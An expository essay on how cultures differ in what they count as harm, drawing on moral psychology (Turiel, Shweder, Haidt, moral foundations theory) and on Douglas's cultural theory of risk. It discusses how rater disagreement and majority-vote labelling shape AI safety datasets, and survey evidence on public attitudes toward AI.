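# Cultural variation in what counts as harm and its effect on AI safety judgments

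## What harm, risk and culture mean in this debate

People in different societies disagree about which outcomes count as harms, how serious those harms are and who should be held responsible for them. AI developers constantly face this disagreement because they must judge harm to decide what a chatbot should refuse to write, which examples to use in training its filters, and which dangers of a new model deserve attention before release. They usually want a single answer for a product used almost everywhere.

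People from different cultures can disagree about whether the same social media comment is harmful. In one comment, the writer exclaimed "Disgusting!" and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need "to wise up". *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings for this and about 4,500 other comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) later grouped the raters by the values that prevail in their countries. All five of the comment's raters from countries with strong traditional values judged it harmful, while none of the eight from secular countries did.

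Thirteen people is a very small sample, and Saakyan and colleagues picked the comment as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often such splits occur. It also doesn't show that traditional societies simply take offence more easily. A comment from a different dataset sent best wishes to Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality, and this time the objections came from the secular countries that had made little of the insult to the Church. Eleven of their 15 raters marked the comment as harmful, compared with one of five from countries that are also secular but value security more than self-expression.

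The ratings do not show exactly what the raters disagreed about. A rater who does not flag an insult to a church may think it is harmless, harmful but too slightly to mention, or harmful only if violence follows.

### Four terms and three disagreements

A harm is a setback to a person, a group or a thing that someone judges worth preventing. The words "someone judges" carry a good deal of weight here, since a definition that simply listed bodily injury and financial loss would settle the dispute in advance. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a chatbot that gives confident advice on drug doses. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it came about. Risk combines severity with likelihood, and in the simplest engineering version one multiplies the two:

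risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

No society drives risk to zero, so each settles, openly or not, on a tolerable risk, the level it accepts in a given context.

People can disagree about risk under this formula in three ways. First, they may disagree about whether an outcome, such as an insult to a church, is a harm at all. Someone who thinks it is not has no severity to enter, and accident statistics will not change their mind. Second, they may agree that an outcome is a harm but disagree about how bad it is. If two assessors both expect a wrong dose once in 10,000 conversations, and one scores the resulting injury as ten times more severe, their risk estimates differ tenfold even though they agree on the facts. Third, they may disagree about how likely the harm is. Evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, at least in principle. Sometimes both sides are right because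 they face different dangers. A bad medical chatbot, for example, may well do more damage in a district with one doctor than in a district with fifty.

In practice the three are hard to tell apart. In the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, custom forbids a widow to eat fish. Americans see the rule as an arbitrary convention. But Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) explain in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* that people in the town believed that fish excites the sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans presumably also think it wrong to insult a spouse. On this reading, the apparent clash of values is a dispute about the consequences of eating fish. The reading seems incomplete, though, since an American who accepted the claim about fish could still deny that anyone can wrong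 a dead man.

### Whether harm is one idea everywhere

The case of the widow comes from a long argument in moral psychology about whether all moralities are ultimately about harm. Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, held that they are. In Turiel's account, children learn to sort acts by their consequences. Hitting and stealing hurt other people, so children regard them as moral violations, wrong in any country and even if adults allow them. Wearing jeans to a school that requires a uniform breaks a convention, so it is wrong there but fine at a school with other rules. Acts that mainly affect the actor belong to a personal domain that is no one else's business. Researchers found the same sorting in several non-Western countries and in an Amish-Mennonite community in the United States.

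The anthropologist Richard Shweder drew the opposite conclusion from fieldwork. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012, the online edition of a 1987 study) compared Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar with families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian participants treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as binding on everyone, and Shweder's team found almost no sign that they regarded any rules as mere convention. Shweder later described three moral codes that every culture uses to a different degree. The ethics of autonomy protects individuals and their choices, and is expressed in terms of harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community is based on duty, respect and conduct that befits one's role. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who must avoid pollution, and degrading acts are wrong even when they hurt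 nobody. In Shweder's view, secular Western societies have developed the code of autonomy and mistaken it for the whole of morality.

Turiel and two colleagues replied to Shweder using his story of a widow who eats fish. They argued that his stories meant different things in India and in Chicago, so the Indian participants may well have seen victims where the Americans saw none. In their view, the study had therefore not shown that a morality can exist without concern for harm.

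Haidt, Koller and Dias designed their 1993 experiment to meet that objection. They wrote five stories intended to offend without hurting anyone. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then does not go. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The team interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in Brazil, where they chose Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the prosperous south. Half were adults and half were children aged ten to twelve, with each age group split evenly between well-off and poor participants. The children did not hear the chicken story. After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the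 respondent, whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether the custom would be wrong in a country where people followed it. The figures below are percentages for adults, averaged across the five stories.

| Adults | Saw a harm of any kind | Would stop or punish the actor | Called the act wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poor | 40 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, well-off | 41 | 35 | 26 |
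| Porto Alegre, poor | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, well-off | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poor | 34 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, well-off | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, but they differed greatly in how much they condemned. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. In those answers, poor Philadelphians called 60 per cent of the acts wrong everywhere, compared with 10 per cent for students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether people felt bothered matched whether they judged an act universally wrong in 70 per cent of cases, while whether they saw harm matched in only 56 per cent. In the permissive groups, harm was the better match, at 66 per cent compared with 55 per cent for being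 bothered.

These results are hard to reconcile with Turiel's view, although the study has weaknesses. In Philadelphia every well-off respondent was White and every poor one was Black, so the effects of class and race can't be separated there, but the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all the respondents were White. The team also recruited adults differently in each city. Adults saw some harm in the supposedly harmless stories in 38 per cent of cases, often to the actor's own health or conscience, and most saw harm in the story about the kissing siblings. Only 12 per cent of the adults' stated reasons appealed to anything like divinity, one of Shweder's three codes, and many of those were about the chicken story. The experiment is better evidence that people can condemn acts they don't report as harmful than that their condemnation follows Shweder's codes.

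Haidt and other psychologists later replaced the codes with moral foundations theory, which posits a fixed set of universal concerns whose weight varies by culture. Harm falls under care, one of the original five foundations; the others were fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's first questionnaire worked poorly across cultures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such questionnaires, found little support for its structure outside the West, and the five expected factors did not emerge in a study of 27 countries. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) built a second version from data on 25 populations and split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values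 Survey community*, purity and loyalty scores on the new version were lowest in WEIRD nations and considerably higher in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. The researchers caution, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), that their respondents were people "educated enough to complete the surveys online", which is an important limitation given the class differences found in 1993.

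Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein defend the central place of harm in morality by redefining the word. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. They argue that harm in this sense depends on the perceiver, comes in degrees, and is perceived quickly and without reasoning. People then judge an act immoral to the extent that it breaks a norm, feels bad and seems harmful. Cultures differ in their judgments because they differ in what they see as an agent (a person, a corporation or a god), a patient (a child, an animal, a nation or a soul) and a means of causing damage (a blow or witchcraft). Schein and Gray cite the Brahman belief that an eldest son who eats chicken after his father's funeral condemns the father's soul to suffering. For people who hold this belief, breaking the dietary rule harms a victim.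 Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, also find that harm is a common theme in ethnographies of moral values.

Schein and Gray answer that the researchers called the acts in the 1993 stories harmless, but the participants did not. The 38 per cent gives them some support. Their answer does not explain the table, however, because poor and well-off adults reported harm at similar rates but condemned the acts at very different rates. To explain this difference, Schein and Gray need people to sense harms that they do not report, and they do argue that a slow, explicit question misses the intuition. They also argue that causation runs both ways, so that people who already think an act is wrong begin to see victims in it. That is plausible, but it makes a perceived victim much weaker evidence that people saw harm before they judged the act wrong. A critic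 writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology asked whether a theory that reduces every moral construct to harm might be too good to be true. Once spiritual defilement counts as harm, it is indeed hard to name a condemned act that the theory could not accommodate.

More specific versions are easier to test. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable predicted their moral judgments, usually better than the moral foundations did. The studies compare political camps, and it remains to be shown whether countries divide in the same way.

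The rival accounts lead to different lists of AI harms. Suppose a user, alone at home, asks an image generator for a picture of the national flag used as a bathroom rag. On Turiel's account, the picture has no victim and so doesn't belong on a global list, which can be short and the same for everyone: violence, theft, injustice and violated rights. A country could still forbid the picture as a local convention. If Shweder is right, many users will think the picture is wrong without believing that it hurts anyone. A list based only on injury and rights would not cover it, so developers would have to add disrespect and desecration. Moral foundations theory implies that everyone's list should include the offense, under loyalty, but that raters will disagree about its weight, so the variation should show up mostly in severity scores. For Schein and Gray, harm is the only category, so it is useful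 to ask raters whom they believe the picture hurts, and how.

### How researchers measure culture

To test these ideas across societies, researchers need to assign people to cultures, and they mostly do it by country. But a person's countries of birth, residence and nationality may differ. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence. A recent migrant may still hold the values of the place they left, and people with several passports may tell a crowd-work platform whichever nationality earns the highest wage. In one set of ratings of AI-generated images, country of birth predicted the raters' judgments and nationality did not. Researchers may seldom have this choice, because most datasets lack the information. A search that yielded 1,062 candidate records found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic details about the raters.

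Language is another stand-in for culture, and it is convenient for experiments on models because their responses can vary with the language of the prompt. But it matches culture only loosely, since Mexico, Argentina and Spain share Spanish, while India has many languages. Davani and colleagues ran their study entirely in English with people who reported high proficiency. Their raters disagreed despite sharing a language, and the study excluded people who don't speak English.

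Other researchers describe culture with scores instead of country names. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede rated countries on dimensions such as individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. Those scores began with a survey of IBM employees, and no comparable waves of surveys have updated them since. Saakyan and colleagues therefore use the World Values Survey, a repeated poll of values around the world, and the map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from it. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, which stress religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and personal choice. Countries close together on the map form cultural zones, even if they are far apart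 geographically. The Latin American zone, for example, includes the Philippines. Splitting each axis at zero divides the map into four cultural quadrants.

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Secular** | Quadrant II | Quadrant I |
| **Traditional** | Quadrant III | Quadrant IV |

The United States falls in quadrant I and India in quadrant III. The raters who disagreed about the Catholic Church came from quadrants I and IV, so their countries all emphasize self-expression but differ on tradition.

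Inglehart and Welzel's two axes explain more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries in the survey's answers. That figure is based on national averages and does not measure how alike people within a country are. The evidence so far suggests they are not very alike. Across the eight datasets, adding a rater's cultural zone to a statistical model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 per cent on average. Davani and colleagues, who gave their raters the moral foundations questionnaire, found that individual moral concerns had a larger effect on the ratings than the average concerns of a rater's country. In the Brazilian and American interviews, well-off and poor adults in the same city differed by 35 to 49 percentage points in how often they called an act wrong everywhere, while adults of the same class in Recife and Philadelphia differed by 7 and 12 points.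 Haidt has since written that class differences within nations were much greater than differences between nations.

A country is therefore a rough proxy for culture, and a quadrant is even rougher. Quadrant II combines Confucian and Orthodox European societies that have little in common beyond falling on the same side of zero on each of the map's two axes. The survey omits some countries and has old data for others, and national scores don't show differences between regions within a country. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the worry that the map stigmatises developing countries, but defend it as a pragmatic place to start. That seems fair for deciding where to recruit raters, but it would be a mistake to infer from the map what any particular rater thinks. An older school of risk research sorts people by way of life instead of by country, along two dimensions called grid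 and group.

### How a judgment reaches an AI system

Cultural judgments can enter an AI system well before training. A safety team lists the hazards of a planned product and scores each for severity and likelihood, leaving out any outcome that nobody on the team regards as a harm. Someone then writes a harm taxonomy, a list of categories with instructions for the raters who will apply it to examples. According to Davani and colleagues, some such human judgments feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters' preferences steer the model's training. Others train safety classifiers, separate programs that flag dangerous content. Still others come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

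Several people often rate the same item, so a developer who needs one label has to combine their answers. A majority vote among the thirteen raters of the comment about the Catholic Church would label it safe, by eight to five. A classifier trained on that label would learn to let similar comments through, and the label would not record that every rater from the traditional countries had objected. The label would have been the opposite if eight raters had come from traditional countries and five from secular ones, with each group voting as before. Recruitment is often very uneven. In one hate-speech dataset, 97 per cent of the raters belonged to a single cultural zone. Many developers now save money by replacing human raters with a model judge, a language model that scores content, and its verdicts depend on the judgments in its training data.

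After release, people use the model in many languages, while regulators and standards bodies decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Differences between countries at this stage need not come from different values or views of harm. For example, a model may fail to recognize a dangerous request in Yoruba because its training data contained little Yoruba, which leaves Yoruba-speaking users in Nigeria with weaker protection.

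## The cultural theory of risk and how well it predicts

The cultural theory of risk is an account of why people fear some dangers and overlook others. The anthropologist Mary Douglas developed it from her work on taboo, and in 1982 she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied it to American politics in *Risk and Culture*. They argued that societies select which dangers to fear in ways that protect their institutions, and that a community worries most about dangers it can blame on people who break its rules or threaten its way of life. If they were right, disagreements about whether AI is dangerous are partly disagreements about who should hold power, and they will occur within every country.

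### Danger and blame

Douglas wanted to show that people in tribal societies who feared ritual pollution reasoned much as Europeans do. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) retells several of her examples. The Hima of Uganda believed that contact with women made cattle sicken and die. The danger to cattle was real, but the belief led people to blame women for it and helped keep the roles of men and women apart. In fourteenth-century Europe, bad water was a constant danger, but it became a political matter only when people persecuting the Jews accused them of poisoning the wells. Douglas saw the same pattern in the 1980s, when many people linked HIV to the supposed immorality of those who had it.

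The mechanism starts with a community facing more dangers than it can attend to. When something goes wrong, people ask whose fault it was. Blaming a rule-breaker strengthens the rule, so those who depend on the rule have a reason to keep doing it. They also have a reason to play down any danger that their own institutions cause. Newcomers learn both habits and sincerely come to see the world that way, and their fears then support those institutions. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan reduces this to the claims that certain fears suit certain ways of life and that people gravitate towards the fears that advance their own way of life.

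Douglas and Wildavsky used the mechanism to explain why Americans in the late 1960s and 1970s felt more at risk although they were living longer. They divided American politics into a Center of markets and hierarchies and a Border of voluntary groups that distrusted both. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal discredited the Center, and the Border grew. But voluntary groups of equals have trouble holding together because they have few ranks to offer members and nobody with the authority to settle quarrels. An outside threat gives members a reason to stay. On this account, fear of industrial catastrophe held environmental groups together, roughly as fear of God holds the Amish together.

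A fear may well help a group survive, but that does not explain how any member comes to feel it. The book is also lopsided, because the calm of a chemical company's managers needs explaining as much as the alarm of the company's critics.

Douglas rejected some critics' reading of the theory as a claim that dangers are imaginary. She thought the phrase "social construction" had misled people and suggested "social construal" instead, because all evidence needs interpreting. Tansey and O'Riordan add that the theory does not dispute technical methods for identifying hazards. That seems right for the poisoned wells, where the explanation works only if the water really was bad and the accusation was false. Some followers go further. In the chapter "Risk and Culture", Adams (2016) writes that "all risk is perceived", because risk concerns a future that exists only in the imagination. Yet Adams then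 uses counts of road deaths to argue that officials greatly exaggerated how many lives Britain's seat-belt law saved, and that argument works only if the deaths do not depend on anyone's worldview.

### Grid, group and the ways of life

Douglas classified communities on two dimensions. Group is the extent to which people belong to a closed group whose decisions limit their choices. Grid is the extent to which outside rules prescribe what people may do, based on their sex, age, rank or descent. Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, gives the example of high-caste Hindus, who belong to a closed group and also follow rules about food and pollution that fix their caste's place among the others. Members of an egalitarian sect belong to their group just as firmly but have no such rank to maintain. Crossing the two dimensions gives four ways of life.

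| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| **High grid** | Fatalist | Hierarchical |
| **Low grid** | Individualist | Egalitarian |

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, set out what each of cultural theory's four types of people should fear. Hierarchists trust authorities and experts, so they worry little about technology that experts manage, but they do worry about crime and other threats to social order. Individualists dislike whatever stops people from bargaining freely, such as the regulation of private business. Egalitarians suspect anyone in authority. They fear secretive and powerful organisations, and irreversible global catastrophes, especially unjust ones. Fatalists live under rules made by institutions that exclude them, and see themselves as outsiders.

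Each way of life also includes a view of how fragile the world is, which Adams illustrates with a ball and a cup. Individualists see the ball resting safely at the bottom of the cup, so experiments do little harm. Egalitarians see it balanced on top of an overturned cup, where a nudge could make it fall. Hierarchists think nature is manageable within limits, presumably set by experts, and fatalists think it is unpredictable. Thompson adds a fifth type, the hermit, who withdraws from all coercive dealings with other people, though survey researchers have mostly left this type out of their studies.

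Adams applies the scheme to Britain's debate about compulsory seat belts. Hierarchists proposed the law, and individualists opposed it in the name of freedom. Egalitarians took little interest until someone pointed out that belted drivers might take more risks and endanger pedestrians. The story fits the theory, but Adams seems to have identified the hierarchists and individualists by the side they took. Researchers who infer people's way of life from their views about a danger can't then use it to explain those views. They first need to establish the way of life from other evidence.

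### What each way of life should fear about AI

The founding texts do not discuss AI, so this part is inferred from the theory and is not a finding. The inference depends on which institutions the adherents of each way of life need to protect and who would be blamed for a given danger.

The theory predicts that hierarchists will worry about people who use AI without authority, such as a criminal with a downloaded model or a prankster who forges a minister's voice. They should worry much less about facial recognition run by the police, or any system that a competent agency has approved. If something goes wrong, they should blame whoever broke the rules and ask for better rules.

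Cultural theory predicts that individualists will see more danger in the response to AI than in AI itself. They would object to a licensing scheme that shuts small firms out of the market, and they would see a faulty product as an opening for a competitor. They would also find predictions of catastrophe hard to believe, because accepting them would justify sweeping controls.

Cultural theory predicts that egalitarians will fear that a few rich companies will control systems everyone depends on, that automated hiring will turn away people who are already poor, and that workers will lose from automation while owners gain. It also predicts that they will readily believe warnings of human extinction, because extinction would be global, irreversible and imposed by a few people on everyone else. But *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) notes that some advocates of responsible development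 have called the focus on extinction a diversion from job losses and misinformation. The theory attributes both sets of fears to egalitarians, so it does not explain this disagreement.

Under cultural theory, fatalists would expect AI to affect them whatever anyone does. They might well tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still see no point in a law against it.

The theory can also support other predictions. An egalitarian might welcome cheap legal advice from a chatbot, or a machine that replaces a prejudiced official. A hierarchist might fear a system that lets junior staff bypass their superiors. The theory will fit almost any result unless researchers write down their predictions before they look at the data.

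### From ways of life to scores

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, built the first scales in the early 1990s from two surveys of residents of San Francisco and Oakland. Nobody had designed the surveys to test the theory, so Dake chose political questions that seemed to fit. Agreeing that the world needs a "fairness revolution" counted towards egalitarianism, supporting less regulation of business towards individualism, and supporting compulsory military training towards hierarchy. Dake later added a scale for fatalism.

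Kahan describes two faults in these scales. Answers to items on the same scale were often poorly correlated, which suggests that the items did not measure a single outlook. And since each way of life had its own scale, the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, leaving the theory with no definite prediction about that person's fears. The wording causes a further problem. Dake's egalitarian items include the claims that big institutions and technological growth are hindering human brotherhood and that the misuse of scientific knowledge is a very serious problem. People who agree with these will probably also rate nuclear power as risky, but the scale then partly measures the attitude it is meant to explain, which is the same circularity that arose in the seat-belt debate.

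Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues call their version of the theory cultural cognition. They use only two scales, one for grid that runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one for group that runs from individualism to communitarianism, so each person's position is a single pair of scores. The full version has 30 statements, including "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" and a claim that the women's rights movement has gone too far. None mentions technology. In samples of the American public, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a scale are related and has a maximum of 1, is consistently above 0.70. A shorter version with six items per scale has an alpha of 0.76 for group and 0.84 for grid.

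These scales are more consistent, though their statements are very close to ordinary American party politics. It is also unclear whether they measure the same thing as Dake's. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, found that items in Dake's tradition separated individualists from hierarchists better and explained more of the variation in judged risk. Neither set was consistently better at predicting the direction of the effects. When Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) analysed both sets together, the fatalist statements grouped with the communitarian ones, even though fatalists are supposed to have weak group ties and communitarians strong ones.

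### Dread, novelty and control

Around the time Douglas turned to industrial risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues were developing the main rival account, the psychometric paradigm. They focused on the characteristics of the hazard rather than the person who fears it. They found that experts rated risks by expected deaths, while laypeople also considered whether victims had a choice, whether the harm was immediate or delayed, and whether many people might die at once. Slovic's team reduced eighteen such characteristics to three factors: dread, the unknown and exposure. Nuclear power, lasers and herbicides scored high on dread and the unknown, and people saw them as very risky. Cars, alcohol and downhill skiing scored low on both and worried people less, regardless of how many deaths they caused.

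The psychometric account seems to predict that people will fear AI, because it is new and most people it affects have little control over it. But *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that perceived benefits had a strong positive effect on how people felt about AI, which more than offset the negative effect of perceived risks.

The early psychometric studies have a major weakness for studying culture because their averaging removed the differences between individuals. Slovic's team averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard and then compared the averages across hazards. If 100 people rate 30 hazards, this leaves 30 points, one per hazard. Those points may lie close to a straight line, which shows why nuclear power worries the public more than skiing, but not why it worries one person and not another.

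### How much each account explains

To compare the accounts, researchers ask how much of the variation in perceived risk each one explains:

variance explained = 1 − (variance left over after prediction ÷ total variance)

Marris and colleagues tested cultural theory and the psychometric approach on the same 201 people in Norfolk, England. The respondents rated thirteen risk issues, judged each on nine psychometric characteristics and answered questions about their worldview. The four worldviews were associated with different patterns of fear, consistent with cultural theory. But worldviews explained at most 14 per cent of the variance in perceived risk, while the psychometric characteristics explained up to 50 per cent.

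The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was harsher about both cultural theory and the psychometric approach. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* estimated that cultural theory explains only about 5 per cent of the variation and the psychometric approach about 20 per cent. It called the psychometric approach's apparent success a "statistical illusion" created by the use of averages. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, in Times Higher Education, puts the psychometric figure at perhaps 15 per cent for how much risk people will tolerate, and attributes opposition to nuclear waste sites mostly to a sense that the hazard is unnatural.

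The last column below converts percentages of variance into the number of times in 100 that one would correctly guess whether a person is more or less worried than average. Tossing a coin would be right 50 times in 100. The conversion assumes that both scores follow a bell curve.

| Account | Estimate | Variance explained | Correct guesses in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory | Sjöberg | About 5% | 57 |
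| Cultural theory | Marris and colleagues, maximum | 14% | 62 |
| Psychometric | Sjöberg | About 20% | 65 |
| Psychometric | Marris and colleagues, maximum | 50% | 75 |

Based on these figures, a worldview poorly predicts what an individual fears. Defenders of the theory have several replies, some better than others.

One explanation for the weak predictions is that unreliable scales understate real effects, because random measurement error weakens any correlation. If a worldview scale has a reliability of 0.5 and a risk rating one of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.35 (12 per cent of the variance) shows up as about 0.22 (5 per cent). This could account for much of the shortfall in Sjöberg's figure. It can't explain all of it, because Johnson and colleagues included the more reliable cultural cognition items and still found only modest predictive power. Prediction improved somewhat among people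 who knew more about politics, perhaps because people have to learn from political debate which fears go with their outlook.

Defenders of cultural theory can also argue that the comparison with the psychometric account is unfair. Saying that you dread nuclear power is close to saying that it is risky, so the first answer naturally predicts the second. A worldview is much less directly related to judgments of risk. It may also affect what people dread, in which case some of the variance credited to dread belongs to the worldview. Marris and colleagues conclude that the two accounts capture different things and work best together, which is more persuasive than ranking them by how much variance each explains.

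Tansey and O'Riordan give a more radical reply. They argue that enthusiasm for testing led researchers to misread the grid and group typology, and that the theory concerns how groups select and frame dangers and does not try to explain differences between individuals. Johnson and Swedlow (2021), in *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis*, likewise describe it as an institutional approach that surprised a field used to psychological ones. On this reading, Sjöberg's figures don't count against the theory. But Sjöberg, in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, notes that proponents have claimed to explain individual differences better than their rivals do. They would have to give up that claim and would need evidence about organisations instead.

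A low average can also hide a group that stands out. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) discuss an American study in which Black men rated risks much as women did. Most of the difference by sex and race came from a small subset of White men who saw little risk anywhere. These men trusted institutions and authorities and held anti-egalitarian attitudes, much as the theory would predict.

### Tests on attitudes to AI

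In the most direct test on AI, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with scales adapted from Kahan's, and also measured general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. They fitted a statistical model to the answers with and without these four values. The model also included demographics and, for the last three rows, whether people expected AI to be beneficial. The figures are percentages of variance explained.

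| Attitude | Without the four values | With the four values |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to benefit personally | 13 | 27 |
| Expects society to benefit | 11 | 26 |
| Supports using AI | 46 | 47 |
| Supports careful management of AI | 9 | 24 |
| Supports government regulation of AI | 8 | 20 |

Most of these gains are larger than Sjöberg's 5 per cent, but they can't all be credited to cultural theory, because grid and group are only two of the four values. The measure of scepticism includes the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to being an opinion about AI. The table doesn't show how large the gains would be without it. The third row shows that once the model includes whether people expect to benefit, their values add almost nothing to the prediction of whether they support using AI. The values seem to affect support mostly by shaping the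 expected benefit, an indirect effect that a simple correlation could miss.

The direction of the effects is a bigger problem for the theory. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as expected, but so were egalitarians, who tend to be wary of new technologies. In the public sample, egalitarianism was even associated with more support for AI weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to temper unfair hierarchies. That is possible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the theory would have explained egalitarian opposition to AI even more easily. The scales also do not measure hierarchy and fatalism as separate outlooks, so two of the theory's four ways of life remain untested.

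A much larger study found a smaller role for values. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used the latest round of the World Values Survey to sort 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven profiles based on their values and social position. To avoid circularity, they built the profiles without the question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, then compared how each profile answered it. The share who said good ranged from 49 per cent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62 per cent among "secular private-choice individualists", but the profiles accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation between individuals. Questions with two possible answers tend to produce low figures of this kind, but the 13-point gap between the extremes is also modest.

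The profiles are not ways of life in Douglas's sense, so the result is evidence against broad value types in general more than against grid and group. Some details do bear on the theory. People willing to let experts make decisions tended to view AI favourably, as the theory predicts for hierarchists, but confidence in government sometimes went with an unfavourable view. Among secular and socially liberal respondents, those who favoured redistribution were less positive about AI, which fits the egalitarian suspicion missing from the American survey. The best predictor, by a clear margin, was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, which is hardly a cultural explanation.

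Researchers sometimes claim support for the theory without measuring people's worldviews. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community*, divided 5,255 American adults into four classes by their concerns about AI, from "Moderate Skeptics" to "Extreme Alarm". The more worried classes also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious problems. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence for cultural theory, but Douglas and Wildavsky predicted that people would play down some dangers and magnify others. The more worried classes may instead be more anxious in general, or more inclined to choose high ratings on surveys.

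Political ideology does not strongly predict views on AI either. In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between packages of AI rules. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred rules aimed at safety, but left-right ideology did not strongly predict any of the choices. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarised issue. Neither result refutes the cultural theory, which classifies people by grid and group rather than left and right. Americans may not yet have learned which view of AI goes with their political side, which would fit the stronger effects among the politically knowledgeable.

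Koçak and colleagues studied arguments instead of surveys, using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. Optimists and pessimists about extinction and jobs disagreed mainly over forecasts and causes. Values and definitions mattered more in disputes about AI companions, where one guest cited reductions in loneliness and another doubted that comfort from a machine was the good in question. These results may be compatible with Douglas and Wildavsky's view that disputes about risk are part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society", even though values were not the main source of disagreement about extinction and jobs. Douglas and Wildavsky also held that people's commitments shape what they believe about the facts, so a clash of worldviews would look the same as a clash of forecasts.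 Telling the two apart would require measuring the guests' worldviews separately.

### Worldviews inside nations

The preface to Thompson's paper warns against explaining risk disputes by national culture. Countries handle the same technology differently, but each also has its own polarised debate, which is missed when national cultures are compared. According to the theory, every society contains hierarchists, individualists, egalitarians and fatalists, in varying proportions.

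A difference between national averages neither confirms nor refutes the cultural theory of risk. In one country, half the people could be egalitarians who rate the danger of AI at 8 out of 10 while everyone else rates it at 4, giving an average of 6. Another country could average 5 for several reasons. Only a quarter of its people might be egalitarians, with both groups giving the same ratings as in the first country. Half might be egalitarians, but with everyone rating the danger one point lower because AI has not reached their workplaces. Or everyone might answer 5 regardless of worldview. The theory holds in the first two cases and fails in the third.

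Researchers easily move between claims about individuals and claims about countries. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, predicts more positive attitudes in individualistic cultures partly because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found them among individualistic Americans. But a pattern among Americans may not explain differences between Americans and Indonesians. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* reports that among 150,000 people in 142 countries, those in more individualistic countries perceived lower risk after allowing for their own experience of harm. This resembles the confidence of Douglas's individualists, but it does not show that the more individualistic people within each country perceive lower risk.

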